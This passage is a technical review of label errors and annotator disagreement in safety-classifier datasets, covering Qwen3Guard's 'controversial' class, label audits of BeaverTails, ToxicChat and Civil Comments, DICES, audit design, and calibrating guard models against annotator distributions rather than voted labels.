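Guo found a similar effect for contested answers. For 19% of the sampled questions in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images with ten human answers each, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer. Among questions that all six tested models got wrong, the share was 66%. Looking for questions that models get wrong therefore turns up disputed answers as well as mistakes, and the models' failure alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

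These percentages won't carry over to guard models. When a classifier with only two classes misreads a mislabelled item, it always picks the recorded label, so its mistake hides the wrong label. This rarely happens with 1,000 categories. The share of wrong labels among flagged items also depends on how often the classifiers fail on correctly labelled items. On CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of test labels are wrong and the best classifiers rarely fail, about half of the few images left after the strictest screens were mislabelled.

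A developer can separate the three cases by asking several careful annotators to relabel the text. If most choose the other label, the recorded one is probably wrong. If they split, the text is contested, and the developer can keep the proportions as a soft label. If most choose the recorded label, the text is hard for the model and worth keeping in the training data.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

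The Qwen Team used disagreement between models to create a third class, "controversial", for Qwen3Guard, its family of guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial texts as those whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Such examples were scarce in the training data of 1.19 million prompts and responses, much of which other Qwen models had labelled by vote.

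The team had noticed that the mix of training examples changes how strict a model is. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to call some borderline unsafe texts safe. They therefore split the data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose model on one half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both models then judged the other half. Texts on which they conflicted became "controversial", and the team repeated the process with the halves reversed. (The technical report says that the strict model received the extra safe examples, which contradicts its own observation about doubling them. Presumably the loose model did.)

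Let p be the unsafe score from a perfectly fitted model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe", so the loose model calls a text unsafe only if p is above 2/3. Doubling the number of unsafe examples instead gives the other model a threshold of 1/3. The method therefore selects texts with p between 1/3 and 2/3, where the two models disagree. A single calibrated model with those two thresholds would select the same texts. Qwen Team chose the actual proportions by testing on a validation set, so the real range may be wider or narrower.

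Each text gets its verdicts from models that did not train on it, so memorised labels are not a problem. But the label "controversial" marks texts near the models' decision boundary, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about. A plainly harmful text could get this label because it uses unfamiliar slang, and a text that divides annotators would not get it if both models were sure of the same answer. Mistakes that the labelling models made consistently would appear in both halves and cause no conflict. The team later refined the labels with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but does not report how many errors this removed.

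The third class, controversial, does let an operator choose a policy. Qwen3Guard treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On the prompts of ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, it scored higher in strict mode, at 91.4, than in loose mode, at 76.0. The labels in the two datasets evidently follow different standards for what is unsafe.

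Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt datasets uses the better-scoring mode for each dataset. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the labels. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model.

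## Audits of safety datasets: how many labels are wrong

Auditors of safety datasets have disputed between 2% and 28% of the labels they examined. The range is wide partly because the datasets differ, but mostly because the auditors chose texts in different ways and counted different things as errors. Some let an algorithm decide which labels were wrong, some reread only the texts where a classifier's output differed from the label, and some picked texts that were hard to classify automatically. None of these percentages can be read as the error rate of a whole dataset.

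### Comparing each label with its neighbours

The broadest and oldest of these audits, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), examined 11 datasets and reported that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong. Seven of the datasets come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments rated for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. The other four contain conversations with AI models: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, and two Anthropic sets, one on harmlessness and one on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). The 6.16% is the share of labels that an algorithm changed, and people checked only a small sample of the changes.

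The algorithm first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours belong to the same true class, so their three recorded labels can stand in for three annotators' labels on one text. Let p be the share of texts that are unsafe and, as before, a and b the labelling error rates on safe and unsafe texts. The chances that one, two or three of these labels all read "unsafe" are

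$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a,\qquad p(1-b)^2+(1-p)a^2,\qquad p(1-b)^3+(1-p)a^3.$$

Counting how often each pattern occurs gives three equations for the three unknowns. The algorithm then ranks the texts in each class by how well their neighbours' labels agree with their own, and changes the labels of the lowest-ranked texts. The estimated error rates determine how many labels it changes, much as in confident learning, but this method doesn't require training a classifier on the suspect labels.

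The equations hold only if neighbouring labels go wrong independently, so the algorithm misses mistakes that annotators repeat across similar texts.

The estimated error rates also look doubtful. For toxicity, the algorithm estimated that annotators had labelled 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic comments as toxic. At those rates, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labelled toxic, even if none of them were, but only 14% have that label. Zhu and colleagues may have estimated the rates on a subset with more toxic comments.

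### What people found on rereading

Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators recheck 2,000 comments from the toxicity dataset, half of them flagged by the algorithm and half not.

| Comments | Share of dataset | Reread | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.8% | 1,000 | 415 |
| Not flagged | 95.2% | 1,000 | 189 |

Zhu and colleagues calculate a hit rate of 69%, since 415 of the 604 errors were among the flagged comments. But flagged comments made up half of the sample and only 4.8% of the dataset. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the dataset gives an overall error rate of 0.048 × 0.415 + 0.952 × 0.189, or about 20%. By the in-house annotators' standard, about four times as many labels were wrong as the algorithm flagged, and it flagged only a tenth of the wrong ones.

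Changing every flagged label also added more errors than it removed by that standard, because the original label was right for 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments. The algorithm was least accurate when it changed labels from non-toxic to toxic. It made 903 such changes, and the annotators agreed with 342 of them.

The 20% probably includes a good deal of honest disagreement. Several people rated each comment in Civil Comments, and Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters called it toxic. If three of ten raters called a comment toxic, a new annotator could easily agree with the other seven.

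Zhu and colleagues also estimate that the algorithm cuts the human effort needed to find toxic comments labelled non-toxic by about 90%. They assume that these errors make up 3% of the dataset, so a person reading comments labelled non-toxic at random would find one error in every 29 comments. If most of the 189 errors among the unflagged comments were toxic comments labelled non-toxic, that person would find one in every five or six, and the reduction in effort would be closer to half.

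### Errors created by converting a dataset

The algorithm changed the most labels in Anthropic's two datasets, 15.1% in the harmlessness data and 12.4% in the red-team data. Many of the errors in both probably arose when Zhu and colleagues converted the data into safe and unsafe labels.

Anthropic's harmlessness data consists of pairs of conversations in which a person marked the less harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labelling the less harmful conversation safe and the other unsafe. If both were harmful, one was wrongly labelled safe even if the person's comparison was correct. The algorithm estimated that these labels carried no information about whether a conversation was harmful.

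The red-team data has one score for each conversation. Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of its full conversation. In one exchange labelled harmful, the user asks for help with a plan and the model asks what kind of help. Excluding Anthropic's two datasets lowers the average share of changed labels from 6.16% to 4.5%.

### Whether cleaning improved the classifiers

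Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original and the cleaned labels. BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 88.4% to 92.1%, but each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the two scores come from different tests. Cleaned labels are easier to predict because the algorithm has made them agree with the labels of neighbouring items. On BeaverTails test items whose labels the cleaning left unchanged, BERT gained 0.4 percentage points. On such items, the gain was about one point for SafeRLHF and the red-team data, and 15 points for the harmlessness data, where the original labels had been close to useless.

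On the 2,000 reread comments, where people had settled the disputed labels, BERT's F1 score for toxic comments rose from 47.3 to 53.9. This doesn't show that the training labels had become more accurate, because F1 ignores safe comments that a classifier correctly passes. When many toxic comments have been missed, calling more comments toxic can raise F1 even if accuracy falls. Changing the labels on the 1,000 flagged comments had this effect, lowering the labels' accuracy from 58.5% to 41.5% but raising their F1 from 0.10 to 0.54.

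### Rereading only the disagreements

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model argues that a response breaks a written policy, a second defends the response and a third gives the verdict. The researchers ran it on 1,785 items sampled from eight test sets and looked at cases where its verdict differed from the recorded label. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

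The researchers changed the labels of 22 of the 150 items in the BeaverTails sample (14.67%) and 39 of the 270 items (14.44%) in the sample from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. (The paper's main text gives the BeaverTails sample size as 180, but only the appendix's figure of 150 fits the percentage.) They had drawn the samples to balance different kinds of content, so these rates do not apply to the full datasets.

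When a classifier chooses which cases to audit, the audit favours that classifier. Suppose a test has 1,000 items in two classes, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the classifier is 90% accurate and makes its errors independently of the labels.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 810 | 90 |
| Classifier wrong | 90 | 10 |

Suppose a classifier agrees with the label on 820 of 1,000 items, so its measured accuracy is 82%. Auditors who make no mistakes reread the 180 disagreements and find that the label is wrong on 90 and the classifier is wrong on the other 90. After they correct the labels, the classifier's measured accuracy is 91%. Its true accuracy is 90%, because the classifier and the label are both wrong on ten of the items where they agree, and the auditors didn't check those.

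If the classifier and the labels share more errors, the inflation grows. With m again the classifier's error rate and j the share of items on which classifier and label are both wrong, the audit reports an accuracy of

$$1-m+j.$$

With 60 shared errors instead of ten, the auditors find 40 of the 100 wrong labels and report an accuracy of 96%. The audit makes the labels look cleaner and the classifier look better than they are. It also makes a classifier whose mean confidence matches its true accuracy of 90% appear six points underconfident.

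CourtGuard's results changed in the expected direction. The table shows accuracy over all 1,785 items for CourtGuard and three competitors. This version of CourtGuard uses two rounds of debate and the smaller of two language models. Two of the competitors, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4, are guard models, and the third is a voting system that combines verdicts from several instances of a language model.

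| System | Original labels | Audited labels | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | 85.5% | 90.7% | 92 |
| Voting system | 85.7% | 89.2% | 64 |
| WildGuard | 84.0% | 87.9% | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.5% | 78.4% | 52 |

CourtGuard was level with the voting system before the audit and 1.5 points ahead afterwards. Some of this lead may be real. But if the voting system contradicted a wrong label that CourtGuard had accepted, the audit left the label unchanged and the voting system was still marked wrong.

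The competitors' gains are evidence that many of the new labels are better, since these systems had no part in choosing the cases. This evidence is limited because language models can misread a text in the same way. The unanimity rule worked against CourtGuard, since one doubtful auditor was enough to keep the old label. But the auditors were judging an argument CourtGuard had already made, which could have swayed all three.

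Some of the changes are open to question. In one case, a user asked how to find garages in Los Angeles that dismantle stolen cars, and the model suggested contacting the police, the vehicle registration office, junkyards and towing companies. The auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe because, in their view, the answer helps people find car thieves, but other careful annotators could well call it safe.

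### When developers review their own misses

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by the company Astroware AI, describes two guard models that classify prompts. Across seven public test sets, the smaller one missed an average of 9.5% of the prompts labelled unsafe and flagged 4.3% of those labelled safe. Astroware reviewed the failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled prompts. As the models' developer, the company had an interest in finding that the errors were in the test sets.

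Earlier studies of model confidence found that when a good classifier contradicts a label, the label is often wrong, so many of a guard model's apparent errors may be labelling errors. But reviewing only those apparent errors reveals little about the true miss rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled unsafe and 1,000 labelled safe, and the guard model passes 95 of the first group. If reviewers decide that 60 of the 95 are safe, the miss rate falls from 9.5% to 35 in 940, or 3.7%. Now suppose that 30 of the prompts labelled safe are in fact unsafe, and the model passes those too. Nobody rereads them, because they count as correct, but including them raises the miss rate to 65 in 970, or 6.7%.

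The same review could also miss false alarms. Some of the 905 prompts that the model flagged and the dataset labeled "unsafe" may be harmless prompts that only look dangerous. Such prompts are probably the most likely to fool both an annotator and a classifier.

### Relabelling without seeing the original label

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Six students saw only the prompt, not the original label. They described what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers then reduced these ratings to two classes, safe and harmful. The new labels matched the originals for 72.5% of prompts, changed from safe to harmful for 15.2%, and changed from harmful to safe for 12.3%.

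The remaining 27.5% comes from prompts selected for difficulty, so it is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. The researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Of these prompts, 70% were marked as adversarial, meaning that the user may have disguised the request. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others.

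The students disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels for these prompts, but they also often disagreed with each other. The share of original labels that were wrong may therefore differ from 27.5%. When two or more students rated the same prompt, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.55. If about half of the prompts were harmful, two students agreed about 78% of the time. A student agreed with the original label almost as often, 72.5% of the time. If every prompt had one right answer and everyone erred independently, these figures would imply that the students were wrong on about 13% of the prompts and the original labels on about 20%. But many of the prompts are probably contested and have no single right answer.

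The students could also remove prompts they found nonsensical or too ambiguous. These removals account for most of the 11% of annotations that the researchers discarded, so disagreement over the original selection was probably even higher.

Ferrao and colleagues offer some evidence that the new labels are better on the whole. They trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set of labels, and its average F1 on held-out data was 0.811 with the new labels and 0.800 with the old ones. The difference is small, and they would need repeated runs to rule out chance.

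### Wrong labels and different policies

The students used WildGuard's own harm categories, so few of their disagreements with the original labels should come from differences in policy. CourtGuard's auditors instead judged every test set by the policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that a changed label does not mean the original benchmark was wrong.

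ToxicChat shows how large this effect can be. Its labels record whether a conversation is toxic and whether the user tried to trick the chatbot into a harmful answer, while CourtGuard judges the chatbot's response. If the chatbot refuses such a request, the original and new labels can differ and both be correct, because they describe different parts of the conversation. Several of the sampled items had no response, and the auditors marked these safe whatever the user had written, because an empty response can't break a policy.

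Some of the changes in BeaverTails look like corrections of plain mistakes. Its annotators had labelled one answer unsafe that described the foxglove plant and warned that it is toxic, and another that covered what forensic investigators look for when they find a body. Neither seems unsafe under any ordinary policy. But according to the dataset's own figures, its annotators agreed on only 81.68% of their safety labels, so a second group would probably dispute many labels even under an identical policy.

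An operator enforcing the MLCommons policy has to treat both kinds of label as noise. Better annotators would have prevented the foxglove error, but they would have given ToxicChat's refused requests the same labels as the original annotators did. A developer can solve that problem only by relabelling the responses or by using the data to train a prompt classifier instead.

### What the error rates mean for benchmark scores

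A classifier that matched every audited label in CourtGuard's BeaverTails sample would have scored 85.3% on the original labels. To score higher, it would have had to repeat some of the labels that three auditors had rejected. Once classifiers come close to a limit like this, further gains may show only that they have learned the original annotators' habits.

Small differences between classifiers are also hard to interpret. Astroware's two models have average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.0, and even a few per cent of wrong labels could account for that gap. If the label errors are random and independent of the classifiers, they shrink the gap but usually preserve the order. The order can reverse if one classifier makes some of the same errors as the labels. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier with 90% true accuracy and independent errors has a measured accuracy of 82%.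 A classifier with 88% true accuracy that repeats half of the label errors has a measured accuracy of 88%, six points higher than the first despite its lower true accuracy.

This favours guard models trained on data from the same source as the test. The safest comparison uses labels made for the purpose. Suleymanov and colleagues also had three annotators label 850 responses to nine kinds of attack under the MLCommons policy. On this set, CourtGuard's best version had an accuracy of 91.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a policy supplied in its prompt, had 91.9%. On the eight audited test sets, CourtGuard had led by about five points. The audit added little to that lead, which was already more than four points on the original labels. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's strong result on the new set to its prompt, which followed the same MLCommons categories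 that the annotators used.

Even purpose-made labels don't settle every case. The three annotators agreed unanimously on 88% of the responses overall, but on only 64% of those to Puzzler, an attack that hides the harmful request in indirect clues. A difference of a few points between systems on Puzzler is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### How to design a sound audit

The simplest sound way to audit labels is to reread a random sample. When wrong labels are rare, reviewers must reread many items to find a few errors, so it is usually more efficient to reread every item where the classifier and the label disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. In the example with 60 shared errors, the classifier and the labels agree on 920 items. A random sample of 300 of these would contain about 20 shared errors, which implies about 60 among all 920. Adding the 40 errors found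 among the disagreements gives about 100, which matches the true total. If the reviewers had found no errors in the 300 sampled agreements, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the agreements were wrong.

Reviewers should see the two groups mixed in random order, without the original label or the classifier's verdict. Otherwise they know which items are suspected of being mislabeled and may look harder for a reason to change those labels. They also need the written policy and a clear rule on whether they are judging the prompt, the response or the whole conversation.

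Each item needs more than one reviewer, because reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who errs on 5% of items will dispute about 50 of every 1,000 correct labels. Real errors may be just as rare among agreements, so half of the "errors" found there could be the reviewer's own. Changing a label only when all reviewers agree it is wrong removes most of these false errors, but it also counts contested items as confirming the original label. It is better to record how the reviewers split and report contested items separately.

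For each disputed label, the auditors should also record whether it is wrong under the policy it was made for or only under the new one. They should report errors on safe and unsafe texts separately, since the two have very different effects when unsafe texts are rare. They should also state what each error rate is a percentage of. For example, in the Civil Comments check, 42% of the flagged labels were wrong, but these errors made up only 2% of the dataset.

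## Studies with many annotators: errors and real disagreement

A single label doesn't show whether other annotators would have agreed. If 70% of all annotators would call a text unsafe, a dataset with one label per text will record it as unsafe 70% of the time and safe 30% of the time. Several labels per text make it possible to estimate the annotator distribution, which is the share of annotators who would choose each answer. For this text, an estimate from five annotators is rough, with a standard error of 0.20, and the majority label is "safe" 16% of the time. With 100 annotators, the standard error is below 0.05.

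### Telling slips from opinions

Even the exact share of annotators who chose each label doesn't separate errors from differences of opinion. Suppose 100 annotators label a set of similar texts, and 80 of them call each text unsafe. Perhaps everyone makes a mistake a fifth of the time, or the same 20 people consistently think such texts are safe. Both explanations fit the counts, so the analyst can tell them apart only by comparing each annotator's labels across texts. Someone who called one text safe has a 20% chance of calling the next one safe if the dissent comes from mistakes, but a nearly 100% chance if it comes from a settled opinion. A dataset therefore has to record who gave each label, and each person has to label many texts.

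Consistent dissent may still be a mistake, since a person who has misread the instructions will misapply them every time.

### DICES and Civil Comments

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more labels per item than the usual three to five. Raters judged a chatbot's last response in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke it into unsafe answers. In the smaller part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of them for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

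For the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Under this rule, a rater with a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, would rate about 15% of harmless responses "unsafe". Overall, 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

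A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The two groups evidently applied different standards, because sampling error is small with 104 raters and most of the differences run in one direction. Adding more raters would therefore not have closed the gap. A classifier that reproduced every expert label would be only 66% accurate when scored against the crowd's vote.

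Civil Comments labels each comment with the share of raters who called it toxic, so anyone who wants two classes has to choose a cut-off. The same ratings can therefore produce different classes. A comment that 30% of raters called toxic counts as toxic at the cut-off Zhu and colleagues used, but not under a majority rule.

### Differences between groups and topics

Which group of raters agrees most depends on the measure. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with one another most by inter-rater reliability, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. White raters agreed most by the size of the largest bloc giving the same answer, which isn't corrected for chance. If the members of a group call 90% of responses safe at random, two of them agree 82% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance is zero. The five racial and ethnic groups had between 13 and 25 members each, so a few unusual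 raters could also have shifted the results.

Agreement between annotators varies widely with what they rate. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four datasets in which annotators rated texts on four- or five-point scales.

| Quality rated | Texts | Average annotators per text | All agree | No answer has more than half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Tweets | 5.9 | 36% | 35% |
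| Unacceptability | YouTube comments | 5.7 | 11% | 34% |
| Hate speech | Tweets | 5.5 | 2% | 63% |
| Offensiveness | Wikipedia discussions and Civil Comments | 32.3 | 0.5% | 60% |

The low figure for offensiveness partly reflects the number of annotators, because 32 people rarely all agree. The first three datasets have similar numbers of annotators, who were unanimous about violence far more often than about hate speech. Part of this difference may come from the choice of texts, since annotators could easily agree if most of the tweets rated for violence contained none.

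### What annotators write when the categories do not fit

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The form offered fixed types of harm, such as bias, violence and sexual content, and an optional comment box. A third of the annotators wrote no comments, and the rest wrote 5,372.

Many comments gave reasons that the form had no place for. Some people judged the prompt and the image separately ("The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is"), even though the instructions asked them to concentrate on the image. Others were disturbed by distorted faces, which a developer would see as a fault in image quality. Annotators often mentioned fear when commenting on images they had not marked as harmful. Nudity sometimes seemed to distract annotators from other concerns, so they might flag an image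 that was both sexual and stereotyped only as sexual. When a form offers only "safe" or "unsafe", two people who see the same things in an image can still label it differently.

The wording of the question also affects how much annotators disagree. Annotators rated each image from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful others would find it. The average for harm to themselves ranged from 0.70 among White annotators to 1.09 among Black annotators. For harm to others, the group averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.24, about half the spread. Wang and colleagues write that annotators judged harm to themselves more consistently, but the agreement scores they report are lower for harm to self (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66). People may agree on what the public objects to while differing in their own reactions. A developer who collects a distribution of annotator ratings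 therefore has to decide which of the two questions to ask.

### Misread tasks, unclear policies and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies why people disagree by learning a short set of rules from each DICES annotator's labels. A rule might predict "unsafe" when the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. The paper then compares these rules with rules learned from the experts' labels.

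Some annotators misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, although the question concerned only the chatbot's response. Better instructions and checks can prevent this. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the remedy is to clarify the policy.

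Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, which raters with less education considered safe. If such differences reflect values, somebody has to decide whose view counts. Oesterling and colleagues add that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values.

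The method explains only part of the disagreement in DICES. Its rules can only make a response count as unsafe, and the comparison looked for rules that the experts lacked, so it explains cases where annotators were stricter than the experts. The crowd's majority was more lenient than the experts much more often than it was stricter. The analysis also seems to cover all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work.

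Another approach is to fix the guidelines before collecting most of the labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 items, revised the guidelines, and then had five annotators label each item. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

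Stronger evidence comes from checking whether different annotators disagree about the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared three human coders with 13 language models and found the disagreements concentrated in the same texts. This suggests that the disagreements come more from the texts or the coding rule than from one careless coder. It does not show whether the texts have no right answer or have one that is hard to find.

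### Why ECE has no single reference

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that outputs the annotator distribution exactly. It always prefers the class that most annotators choose, so its accuracy against the voted label is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% on texts where annotators disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats this gap between accuracy and confidence as underconfidence, and the classifier can remove it only by outputting probabilities that overstate how much annotators agree.

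They tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Annotators judged how the second sentence relates to the first, for example whether it follows from it. The dataset includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. On one part of it, the perfect classifier had a worse ECE (0.25) than RoBERTa, an ordinary fine-tuned language model, which had an ECE of 0.14 before temperature scaling and 0.03 after.

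A classifier's score can be calibrated for one meaning of "correct" and far off for another. If 70% of annotators call a text unsafe, the probability that a large panel's majority votes "unsafe" is close to 1, but the probability that one randomly chosen annotator does is 0.70. If the policy plainly forbids the text, the probability that it breaks the policy is 1, however the annotators split.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the annotator distribution item by item. With two classes, their main measure is the absolute difference between the unsafe score and the share of annotators who say "unsafe". On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by four-fifths but lowered the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the largest errors, but also the number of items on which the model was almost exactly right. Their estimate from just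 20 human labels per item came far closer to the distribution of all 100 labels than RoBERTa did, with or without temperature scaling.

The distance is a proper scoring rule only if the annotator distribution is known. When a developer estimates that distribution from a few labels, the distance can favour exaggerated scores, as absolute error does, so squared distance is the better choice.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one label for each item from its annotator distribution, compute ECE against the drawn labels and average the result over 100 draws. We call this annotator ECE and the usual version voted ECE. The perfect classifier's annotator ECE is zero apart from sampling error. However, opposite errors can still cancel within a bin. Baan and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance item by item.

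### Why voted labels make the temperature too low

Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 texts, always with a confidence of 0.90. On 800 clear texts, where all annotators agree, it is right 90% of the time. On each of the other 200 texts, it predicts the majority label, which only 70% of annotators chose.

The model's verdict matches the voted label on 720 + 200 = 920 texts, so temperature scaling on voted labels raises its confidence to 0.92, with T = 0.90. A randomly chosen annotator would agree with the model on 720 + 140 = 860 texts, so temperature scaling on randomly chosen annotators' labels lowers its confidence to 0.86, with T = 1.21. The model is overconfident, but it appears underconfident on the voted labels because voting turns 60 likely disagreements into agreements.

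The direction of the bias depends on how often the model sides with the majority. On texts where a share q of annotators forms the majority, and the model matches the vote with frequency A, a random annotator agrees with the model with frequency

$$qA+(1-q)(1-A).$$

This is below A whenever A is above one half, so the bias is downward for any model that sides with the majority more often than not. Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for models that, on the contested items, are accurate and more confident than the annotators' agreement justifies. They also show that if a model's confidence does not fall as annotators diverge, its error on individual items grows with disagreement. Anand and colleagues found that confidence does tend to fall in practice. The drop is apparently too small, since the error after temperature scaling rose steadily with disagreement on the three combinations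 of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues plotted.

The formula is the same as the one for random errors in test labels, with an error rate of 1 − q. Penso found that wrong calibration labels make the temperature too high, while Tao and colleagues found that voted labels make it too low. These findings are compatible because Penso corrupted the labels himself, so the minority labels were errors. In the example, the right temperature is 1.21 if the dissenting 30% hold a defensible view and 0.90 if they are mistaken, and no calculation on the labels can determine which is true.

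Tao and colleagues made an artificial dataset of points in three clusters to isolate the effect. In each of the two outer clusters, all the labels belonged to one class. In the middle cluster, 70% of the labels belonged to one class and 30% to another, so the voted label was always the first class. They used voted labels both to train a small network and to calibrate it in three standard ways.

| Calibration on voted labels | Voted ECE | Annotator ECE |
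|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Every method improved the voted ECE and made the annotator ECE worse, so a developer who looked only at the voted ECE would have thought the methods had worked. Temperature scaling gave T = 0.62, which made the network more certain about the middle cluster. If the clusters were equally large, a network that was fully certain of every example would be overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, or 10 points overall, and the three methods came close to that.

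### Calibrating against the annotator distribution

The simplest remedy is to fit the temperature to the annotator shares instead of the voted labels. If only individual labels are available, one label per item from a randomly chosen annotator is enough. Errors from the random choice average out because the calibration set has many items and the method fits only one number. In all eight combinations of dataset and network that Tao and colleagues tested, the annotator ECE with single labels was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE with full shares. The annotator has to vary from item to item, since labels from one person would calibrate the model to that person's views.

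Dirichlet-Soft is more flexible. It recomputes each class's logit as a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, and fits the weights and constants to the annotator shares. LS-TS needs only voted labels. It measures how much probability the model gives, on average, to classes other than the voted one. It then smooths the voted labels, using that average as the smoothing rate, and fits a temperature to the smoothed labels.

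Tao and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets with real annotators and two with simulated ones. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair. They generated labels for two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, from assumed rates at which dermatologists confuse one condition with another. The table gives the annotator ECE, in percent, for one of the two networks they used on each dataset.

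| Dataset | No scaling | Temperature, voted labels | Temperature, one random annotator | Dirichlet-Soft | LS-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| ChaosNLI | 27.8 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| ISIC 2019 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| DermaMNIST | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Dirichlet-Soft reduced annotator ECE by 55% to 87% across the eight combinations, compared with temperature scaling on voted labels. Both ends of that range come from the skin images with simulated annotators. With real annotators, the reduction was 71% to 84%. The Dirichlet method is more flexible than temperature scaling, but when it was also fitted to voted labels, it did worse in seven of the eight combinations.

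Temperature scaling on voted labels still beat no scaling on every real dataset, unlike in the artificial experiment. These networks were so overconfident before scaling that even too low a temperature helped. On CIFAR-10H, for example, voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and annotator shares gave 3.18. Voted labels do the most harm to a model whose confidence is already moderate, because they can move its confidence in the wrong direction.

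None of the four benchmarks is about AI safety, and each has at least three classes, while a guard model usually has two. The number of classes matters most for LS-TS. With two classes, LS-TS returns half of the weight it removes from the voted label to that same label. Suppose 80% of annotators share the majority view on every text, and the model correctly gives that class a probability of 0.80. LS-TS removes 0.20 from the voted label and returns 0.10, so its target is 0.90. The fitted temperature is then T = 0.63, which makes a perfectly calibrated model overconfident. Fitting to one random annotator's label avoids this problem, and should also work for guard models if their labels come from the people whose views the score is supposed to represent. On CIFAR-10H, this method needed only about 250 calibration images to bring annotator ECE below 2%.

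### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

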